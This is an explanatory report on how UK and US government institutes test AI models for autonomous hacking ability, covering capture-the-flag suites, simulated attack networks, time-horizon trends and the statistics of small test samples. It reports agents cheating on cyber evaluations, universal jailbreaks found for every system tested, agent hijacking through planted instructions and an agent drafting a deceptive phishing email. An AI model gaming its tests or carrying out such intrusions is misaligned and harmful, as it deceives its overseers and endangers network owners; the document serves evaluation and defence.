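# Government evaluation of AI systems for autonomous offensive cyber capability and software vulnerabilities

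## What governments test for, and who runs the tests

Governments evaluate AI systems for offensive cyber capability by testing how well they can break into computer systems. Most of the tests are of large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs can also write code, run it and act on the result. Officials want to know whether such a system could attack a real network without a person directing each step, and what governments, developers and network defenders should do if it could. The UK government began this testing in 2023. Much of the published work comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

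By late 2026, the governments testing AI systems for offensive cyber capability had become targets of AI-assisted attacks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) lists recent ones against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. "AI-assisted" can mean only that a person used a model for part of the work, not that the model acted autonomously. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK enterprise networks on their own. He based this on a laboratory test and the NCSC's knowledge of ordinary security practice.

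### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually has several stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker learns which machines and services an organisation runs and which of them outsiders can reach. Initial access is the first foothold, typically control of one account or one machine. This foothold seldom gives the attacker what they came for, so they move to other machines and gain wider permissions, a stage called lateral movement. In the last stage, the attacker carries out their goal, which may be copying confidential files, halting a service or taking administrative control of the whole network.

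A whole attack is much harder than its individual stages because each stage depends on the one before. Suppose an attack needs 32 steps in a row, the length of one simulation that UK AISI uses, and a system completes each step 95 per cent of the time. If it gets one try at each step and the steps are independent, it finishes the attack in about 19 per cent of attempts (0.95 to the power 32). At 99 per cent per step, it finishes in about 72 per cent. A modest gain in reliability at each step can therefore greatly increase how often a system completes an attack, although these figures are only illustrative because real attackers can retry failed steps.

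Some tests do not cover every stage of an attack. UK AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks for rehearsing long attacks. As AISI defined them in 2026, they begin at initial network access, so the model does reconnaissance only on a network it can already reach. Success on such a range is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could get through an organisation's outer defences.

### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, running an operation

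A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in code or configuration that lets someone do what the system's owner never intended. It is a zero-day if the software's maintainers don't know about it and so have no fix. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to gain control over a system. Many flaws are never turned into exploits, because other protections block them or the conditions that trigger them rarely occur, so a model may find many flaws and exploit few. Running an operation takes different skills, because the attacker has to link many actions across many machines, keep track of a plan, remember what worked and back out of approaches that fail.

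Evaluators usually test the narrower skills with capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained hacking puzzles that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. Even the hardest CTFs test skills in isolation, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, whereas a real attack joins dozens of steps across several parts of a network. Evaluators use ranges to measure how well a model can join those steps.

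A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records the first model to complete any expert-level cyber task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. In the same period, success rates stayed low on the second and third of nine flags in one of the institute's ranges. The two abilities also have different consequences. A model that finds flaws is as useful to a maintainer repairing software as it is to an attacker. A model that can run an operation threatens even organisations whose software has no secret flaws, if they have left known ones unrepaired.

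### Acting alone and helping a person

Autonomous offensive cyber capability is the ability of an AI system to plan and carry out an attack on computer systems without step-by-step human direction. Evaluators test for it by having the model attempt a task without human help. They test separately for what researchers call uplift, which is how much better a human attacker does with the model than without it. To measure uplift, they recruit people, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, and compare their work on a task with and without AI. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* likens this design to a randomised controlled trial.

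Before it opened, UK AISI looked at both whether LLMs could help novice attackers and whether AI agents could act autonomously. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes a study with the security company Trail of Bits, whose experts broke each stage of a cyber-attack into tasks and scored LLMs on them against expert performance. They concluded that the LLMs of 2023 might help a novice with a limited number of those tasks. The study had no comparison group of people working without an LLM, so the conclusion rests on expert judgement. For autonomy, AISI presented work by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR told an agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered, and gave it no other input. The agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted a deceptive email, but failed to set up an account to send it from.

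An autonomy score tends to understate what a person and a model could do together. According to Help Net Security, UK AISI acknowledged in December 2026 that a human steering the agent could improve on its latest results, but it did not measure that help. An autonomy score also does not show who would benefit. A model that stalls halfway may be very useful to a skilled attacker who can supply the missing step, but almost useless to a beginner.

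### The evaluators

The British government launched UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It took its present name on 14 February 2025. By early 2024 it had about two dozen researchers. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Besides hacking, its remit covers chemical and biological weapons, the manipulation of people and the strength of developers' safeguards.

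AISI has little power. It is not a regulator, developers decide for themselves whether to release a model, and AISI says its tests are not "government safety certificates". The New York Times reports that its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models. The researchers share much of their work only with certain agencies and companies. AISI is also limited in what it can pay, and most staff can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to join.

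CAISI has a similar origin but a more commercial brief. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. It has since been renamed again, and its current official page is NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change is consistent with President Trump's order that federal agencies drop the words "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware covered in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The tests from 2025 and mid-2026 were published under the name CAISI.

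The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, including cybersecurity. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models and has instructions to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Other agencies provide classified expertise. A presentation by NIST (2026) describes a taskforce, chaired by CAISI, that includes the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War. The presentation also lists tests in which the AI system is the target rather than the attacker. The main one measures agent hijacking, in which an AI agent is made to follow instructions planted in the material it reads.

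UK AISI has more government funding than CAISI. The New York Times reports £360 million in government backing for UK AISI and about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. The size of the gap is unclear because the American figure covers one year and the British figure has no stated period.

The NCSC, which opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, advises organisations on defending themselves. It contributes knowledge of how networks are secured in practice to UK AISI's tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the institute built its harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. When results come out, the NCSC uses them to advise organisations, for example to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline old systems that nobody can repair or monitor. Haigh conceded that none of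 this advice was new and that the test results had only made it more urgent.

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, and an international network links some of them. AISI's publications index includes a joint exercise from July 2025 on testing agents, which covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. The UK and US institutes cooperate most closely. They jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they published in July, covers a Chinese model.

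### One evaluation, step by step

UK AISI said at the outset that it could not test every release, so it chooses models by estimated risk, using the computing power spent on training and the number of people likely to have access as rough guides. Testers then need access to the model, preferably before its public release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, lists what they need from a developer: a "helpful only" version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, the version meant for release, a way to turn safeguards on and off, and regular talks with the company's own testers. They also want to be able to fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen tasks.

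Cyber safeguards are a developer's refusal training and misuse filters. Testers often switch them off because a refusal would hide what the model can do. The resulting score measures what the model can do for someone who has bypassed the safeguards, but not how hard they are to bypass. This scenario is realistic, since by the end of 2025 UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a range of harmful requests, for every system it tested. In 2026 its testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Safeguards are even easier to remove from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

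A model by itself only produces text. To let it act, testers put it in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and memory, and repeatedly passes its commands to a computer and feeds back the output. Building a good scaffold is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out the most that a model can do. In an experiment in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of work on the scaffold raised an unchanged model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold needed only about 13 per cent as much text as an unoptimised one to reach a success rate of 25 per cent. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Tuning the scaffold on the same tasks later used for scoring can make a model look more dangerous than it is, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks apart.

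Evaluators also set a token budget, which caps how much text the model may process in one attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. In its April 2026 tests, UK AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for easier CTFs, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for ranges. The best model was still improving when it reached the range limit, so its score depended partly on the cap, and an attacker with more money could allow more tokens.

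The testers then run each task several times, because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Ten repeats per task was the norm in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and five are common where budgets are large. These samples are small enough that if a model's true success rate on a task is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points over ten runs and about 22 over five. Averages over many tasks are much steadier, but a range is a single task, so small differences between two models on it may be luck.

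Scoring a CTF is simple because the model either returns the flag or does not. On a range, testers count both the steps completed and the runs that reached the end. Completed runs matter separately because an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one to succeed. The institute grades its CTFs by the experience a human would need, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert, and asks experts to estimate how long each task would take a person. Any error in those estimates carries over to every claim about the length of task a model can complete.

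Another weakness of automatic scoring is that an agent may get the flag in a way the designers did not intend. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and CAISI has published research on the same problem. Testers therefore also read transcripts, which record what an agent did.

How long an evaluation takes depends on the results. Under the scheme in *Early lessons*, a light automated round takes a few days of testing, or one to two weeks including checking and write-up. A surprising result leads to one to two weeks of manual work, with some probing by experts. A large jump in capability leads to several more weeks of work, which may include an uplift study. Developers receive the findings and can use them to strengthen their safeguards. Government agencies receive more information than the public because the institute does not publish the details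 of dangerous tasks or any sensitive results.

### From chat questions to simulated networks

By its own account, UK AISI mostly tested models in 2023 by questioning them in a chat window. By May 2024 it was also using capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, and AISI (2024) found that publicly available models could solve simple ones aimed at high school students but struggled with university-level problems. The institute also ran private CTFs, whose solutions could not have been in any model's training data. The models did about as well on those, so memorised answers were unlikely to explain the results.

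*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticised CTFs for their lack of realism, low complexity and near absence of defenders watching for intruders. To address these limits, the institute built its own ranges, with varied operating systems and realistic network layouts. The early ranges were still easy targets in one respect, because they had no active defenders and did not penalise models for actions that would set off an alarm. In April 2026 UK AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models, and it went on to build hardened ones. It still uses CTFs as well. They are easy to repeat and come in graded levels of difficulty, which makes them better suited than a handful of ranges to tracking change from one model to the next.

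## Short hacking challenges and the length of task a model can finish

UK AISI's narrow cyber suite contains 96 capture-the-flag challenges, each testing a specific hacking skill. AISI uses it to measure how often a model solves tasks at a given difficulty. It also uses the suite to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. In May 2026 AISI reported that this horizon had been doubling every few months. By then the newest models were solving almost all of the longest tasks in the suite, so AISI could no longer use it to find the limit of their abilities.

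### The tasks and the scores

Some of the tasks involve reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Others involve attacking web applications, getting past cryptographic protections, or finding and exploiting flaws in software. Each task is scored pass or fail.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the number of tasks at each of the four difficulty levels in a 70-task subset that allows comparison with older results.

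| Level | Typical experience | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The grades are approximate. In December 2025 AISI had put apprentice level at less than one year of experience. The subset has so few expert tasks that a model would raise its expert score by 12.5 percentage points if it went from never solving one of them to always solving it.

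Models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice tasks on average in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026, and the model succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert tasks.

That 73 per cent is not directly comparable with AISI's older scores. It comes from attempts with the larger budget of 50 million tokens, and AISI's chart for the two harder levels covers only models released since August 2025. AISI's longer series goes back to November 2022, but it covers the two easier levels with the smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens.

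### Which settings change a score

A CTF score depends on both the model and how evaluators run the test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a 2025 joint exercise by the international network to find which testing choices matter most. UK AISI led the cybersecurity strand and ran the tests with the EU AI Office and Australia, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The institutes wanted to improve their methods rather than rank models, so they anonymized the two open-source models they tested as Model E and Model F.

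The testers used two public sets of tasks. Cybench has 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, and Intercode has 79 tasks that were much easier for both models. In the baseline test, each model had ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running shell commands and Python code. The testers then varied the settings one at a time and used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each.

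Most of the settings made little difference. Extra instructions to reason step by step had no significant effect, and neither did removing one of the tools. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it covers. The testers also varied temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Model E did worse at temperatures above 0.85, while Model F hardly changed, possibly because its other settings already limited the randomness. Using one temperature for every model may therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

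Doubling the token limit to 5 million barely changed Model E's success rate on Cybench, even though the model had used its whole budget in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts under the original limit. It had been using tokens without getting closer to a solution. The testers also simulated lower limits by counting finished runs as successes only if they had solved the challenge in fewer tokens. Both models had made nearly all their gains before 1 million tokens. When a model hits its limit, evaluators therefore need to raise the limit before concluding that it caused the failure.

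Uncertainty about the average success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, so running ten added little. Results on individual tasks still varied a lot from one attempt to the next. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did so on 39.

For situations where one success is enough, Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

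AISI warns that bugs in the test also sometimes stop an agent from solving a task, which makes the model look weaker than it is. Pass rates do not reveal these bugs, so evaluators look for them in transcripts, as they do for cheating. In the joint exercise, analysts checked transcripts for faulty test machines, repetitive searches, invented facts and tasks the agent had abandoned.

### From success rates to a time horizon

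Four difficulty levels measure progress only coarsely, so AISI adopted a finer measure, the time horizon, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, explains how it applies this measure to hacking.

AISI measures a task's length as the time a cybersecurity expert would need to complete it. It timed people on over a third of the tasks, and for the rest it relies on experts' estimates, which may be too high or too low. It then runs each model on the tasks and records how often the model succeeds. Models tend to do worse on tasks that take people longer, so AISI fits a curve relating success to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve gives an 80 per cent chance of success.

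AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the suite, with 2.5 million tokens per task.

The usual choice of curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which p is one half. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80 per cent horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). Two models with the same 50 per cent horizon of one hour can therefore have quite different 80 per cent horizons, such as 15 minutes if β is 1 and 30 minutes if β is 2.

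AISI uses a version of this formula. Its May post does not name the curve, but *More compute, more capability*, which AISI published around the start of July 2026, describes "a penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". A penalised fit adds a term that discourages extreme values, which helps when a model almost never fails. "Token-censored" suggests that the fit accounts for runs that the token limit cut short. Neither post gives the penalty or the fitted steepness, so outsiders could not reproduce the horizons from the posts alone.

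Researchers disagree about whether the logistic curve has the right shape. One alternative assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. The chance of success is then 2^(−t/h), and a 50 per cent horizon of one hour implies an 80 per cent horizon of about 19 minutes, which is within the range of the logistic examples. The two curves can differ much more at 99 per cent reliability, where this alternative gives a horizon of about 52 seconds and the logistic curve with β at 2 gives about six minutes.

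*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that horizon curves cannot show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, but repeated runs can. It cites a preprint by Pranay Mahendrakar, who concludes that the choice between accounts of how this risk changes barely affects the trend in 50 per cent horizons but affects every forecast at high reliability. Forecasts at AISI's 80 per cent threshold depend more on that choice than forecasts at 50 per cent would, yet 80 per cent is still far below the reliability most people would expect of a finished product.

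### How fast the horizon has grown

AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential trend to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In December 2025 it reported that the 50 per cent horizon had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It put the doubling time at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, so progress could have been faster.

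In February 2026 AISI made a new internal estimate that the 80 per cent horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. AISI published the estimate in May.

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is about 2.8 for a doubling time of eight months and about 5.9 for 4.7 months. Over two years, the factors are 8 and about 34.

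AISI describes the shorter doubling time as an acceleration, but some of the difference may come from the data. The December chart starts in early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024. The December chart also relied entirely on experts' estimates of task length, whereas by May AISI had timed people on over a third of the tasks.

The 4.7-month doubling time is based on only a few models, so AISI recalculated it without each one in turn. The result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which shows that no single model produced the trend. The check would not detect an error that affected every model, such as a poor estimate of how long the hardest tasks take people.

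AISI calculated from METR's software engineering results that the 80 per cent horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, a roughly 7.2-fold increase each year. METR's tasks differ from AISI's and cover a broader set of skills, so the similar pace in both makes it less likely that the trend is peculiar to AISI's suite. However, both organisations use human completion times as a proxy for difficulty, so their results could share a weakness in method.

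Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either the eight-month or the 4.7-month trend predicted. In May, AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Where the suite runs out

AISI's suite made that question harder to answer because it has few long tasks. To find the length at which a model's success falls to 80 per cent, evaluators need tasks long enough for the model to fail fairly often. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of those six on every attempt, and it solved the other on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the limit.

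AISI therefore fitted the curve with almost no failures on the longest tasks to show where success starts to fall. It estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which meant randomly resampling the tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculating the horizon each time. The resulting ranges for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had very high upper ends. Bootstrapping also cannot account for long tasks missing from the set, which might have been harder or easier for the models, and AISI had timed only a few people on the six long tasks it had.

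The length of a task is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. In April, with up to 50 million tokens, Mythos Preview failed 27 per cent of its attempts at expert tasks. In the May results, it solved all the longest tasks with a twentieth of that token limit. This may be partly because AISI had since received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model, which performed better. But AISI also notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can solve every task shorter than two hours.

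A METR staff note (2026) makes the more general point that many benchmarks based on human abilities stop being useful as models become very good. AISI's ranges were also becoming less useful, as the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed both of the weakly defended ones by May.

### The case for and against the token cap

AISI chose the 2.5 million token cap so that horizons would be comparable over time. If newer models had larger budgets, evaluators could not tell how much of an improvement came from the model and how much from the extra tokens. Without the cap, the best models also succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

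Some evidence suggests that tests with a low token cap can still rank models correctly. In July 2026, AISI matched open-weight models with closed models of similar ability, using 70 tasks and the cap of 2.5 million tokens. The matches stayed the same when AISI used all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens.

*CT0* (2026), a paper on a model built for cybersecurity, argues more broadly for a fixed, disclosed budget. Its example is the Cybench scores that developers publish. OpenAI reports whether a model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts, while Anthropic lets its models use extended thinking. The paper accepts these scores as upper bounds for judging risk, but objects that they are published without details needed to reproduce them and cannot be compared with the result of a single attempt on a fixed budget.

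The main argument against AISI's cap is that it hides much of what recent models can do. The evidence comes from AISI itself. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, its March 2026 work with the AI security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In the joint exercise, by contrast, extra tokens stopped helping before 1 million. AISI's explanation is that many earlier models lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes, and that this began to change with models released around November 2025.

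In AISI's tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a little over four doublings, can therefore make a large difference. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, enough to change the conclusion of a risk assessment.

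Many attackers can also afford larger token budgets. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluators pay much more because they have to repeat many tasks on many models. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for evaluators to use, and that cost indicates what an attack might cost.

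In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 five attempts at each of 71 of AISI's CTFs, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the limit, meaning that at their current rate a tenfold increase in tokens would add at least one percentage point. Newer models solved more tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens. The gains in tasks solved and consistency were greatest on the harder tasks.

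These results came from a simple scaffold, so a determined attacker might get better results from the same models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range of token limits. This would let evaluators keep the comparability AISI wanted from its cap without relying on one low limit.

The token cap affects the measured trend as well as individual scores. Using its own CTFs and METR's software tasks, AISI compared the length of each task with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve it. A task that takes a person a minute typically takes an agent thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task takes millions. A fixed cap is therefore most likely to cut off attempts at the longest tasks, which newer models are beginning to solve. Token use varies a lot, however. Mythos Preview, for example, completed tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million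 tokens.

For models released in the year before the July post, the trend in horizons was about 60 per cent steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the estimated 80 per cent horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI did not publish a doubling time for the larger budget. As a rough illustration, a trend 60 per cent steeper than doubling every 4.7 months would double about every 2.9 months, or grow about 17-fold in a year. The real figure could differ because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period.

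The 14-hour estimate should also be treated with caution because the longest task in the May suite took 12 hours. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the estimate extrapolates beyond the data. AISI says it now tests frontier models at several budgets and is looking for ways to predict results at larger budgets from runs at smaller ones. As of 26 October 2026, AISI's index of posts listed no later update on cyber horizons.

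## The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, two weakly defended test networks

AISI tested models on two cyber ranges in the spring of 2026. The Last Ones simulates a company's office network, and Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical machinery. No model had finished either range before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in some of its runs.

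### The two networks

The Last Ones has about 20 hosts (computers and servers) on four subnets (separate sections of a network). The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to McFadyen and colleagues, who reanalysed AISI's data from the range, the goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. To do this, the model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move between machines and work out how an unfamiliar program operates.

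The 32 steps form nine milestones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* says they run from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* calls the steps checkpoints in a largely sequential path, so a model usually can't skip a hard one. Experts deliberately placed the vulnerabilities to form this path. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped design and build the network, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes a note of thanks from AISI.

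The model works from a machine running Kali Linux, which includes standard security-testing tools. Each run allows up to 100 million tokens, more than any current model can hold in its context window, so the scaffold periodically replaces older parts of the record with a summary. The scaffold gives the model feedback on whether it has completed the whole task, but not on whether it has passed intermediate steps.

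Cooling Tower has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The range combines ordinary office IT with operational technology (OT), the specialised systems that monitor and control industrial equipment. An attacker who knows a lot about one may know little about the other.

### Why a chain is harder than its parts

If a model gets one try at each of n independent steps and completes each with probability p, it finishes the chain with probability pⁿ. Over 32 steps, a model that is 95 per cent reliable at each step would finish about 19 per cent of the time and one that is 98 per cent reliable about 52 per cent, although the two would perform almost equally well on any single step.

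These figures leave out retries, which a model on the range can make until it runs out of tokens. If each try at a step succeeded half the time, a model with one try per step would almost never finish the chain. With five tries, it would complete each step about 97 per cent of the time and the whole chain about 36 per cent of the time. With ten, it would complete the whole chain about 97 per cent of the time.

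Retries help this much only if each one has a fresh chance of success. A model that lacks the idea it needs will keep failing, and some steps are much harder than others. AISI found an example in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11.

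AISI cannot tell from such a curve why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for that step, or it may be unable to sustain a plan over millions of tokens. The difference matters for forecasting because developers are trying to make models better at long tasks of every kind, and that could fix a weakness in planning without anyone training the model to hack.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents an open benchmark with several ranges, reports that the systems it covers missed hidden parts of the networks that they could have attacked and struggled with long chains of actions after breaking in. Their results also varied widely from one run to the next.

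### The results, from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 of the 32 steps over ten runs and never finished. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs and finished three of the runs.

The three finished runs account for much of the difference between those averages. They contributed 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps, only two more than the average for Opus 4.6.

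The same figures suggest that the range is unevenly difficult, and that Mythos Preview's failures probably clustered at a few hard steps later in the chain. Its unfinished runs ended after about 18 steps on average, though there were only seven of them. If a model with a 30 per cent finishing rate were equally likely to fail at every step, it would be about 96 per cent reliable per step, and its unfinished runs would end after about 12 steps on average.

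In May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten runs, the first time any model had done so. AISI concluded that a developer can substantially change a model's abilities without releasing it under a new name. The Decoder reports that the newer checkpoint went to Anthropic's partners, the roughly 50 companies to which Anthropic had restricted access.

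AISI pointed out that the first checkpoint got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower, so its failure there provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The result did not show that factories and power stations were safer from the model than offices.

Cooling Tower also shows why step counts from different ranges are not comparable. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Under the simple assumptions above, those rates correspond to about 98 per cent reliability per step on The Last Ones and about 84 per cent on Cooling Tower. Cooling Tower's seven steps were therefore, on average, much harder for the model than the 32 steps of The Last Ones.

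By July, The Last Ones was becoming too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. In a joint assessment with AISI, CAISI (2026) reported that the most cyber-capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. A model that averages 28.5 steps can improve by only 3.5.

### What ten runs can support

The share of ten runs that a model finishes is an estimate of its true rate, the share it would finish if AISI could repeat the test indefinitely. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true rate in about 95 per cent of repeated experiments.

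The usual textbook formula works badly for so few runs. It gives an interval of zero width for a model that never finishes, as if ten failures had proved that success was impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a finishing rate p̂ over n runs, its limits are:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Applied to the ranges, the formula gives these intervals:

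| Model and range | Runs finished | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The intervals for the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview overlap from 31 to 60 per cent. Overlap alone does not settle whether two rates differ, so a direct comparison is better. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, chance alone would divide nine successes between two sets of ten runs at least as unevenly as six and three about 37 per cent of the time. These runs therefore don't establish that the newer checkpoint is more reliable than the first, though it may well be twice as reliable.

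The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence of improvement, though it is also weaker than it looks. Even if the first checkpoint had failed all ten runs, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as three successes to none about 21 per cent of the time between equally capable checkpoints. Two results in the same direction are more convincing than one, and the newer checkpoint may also have got further in the runs it did not finish. AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30 and 60 per cent.

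Opus 4.6 did not finish in any run, but its true finishing rate could still be as high as 28 per cent, so its interval overlaps with that of the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. AISI's case that Mythos Preview was a step up therefore rests partly on its higher average number of steps completed, 22 against 16. Step averages use more of the information in each run than a count of finishes does, but the steps within a run are not independent. One hard step can block all the later ones, so ten runs of 32 steps provide much less evidence than 320 separate tests.

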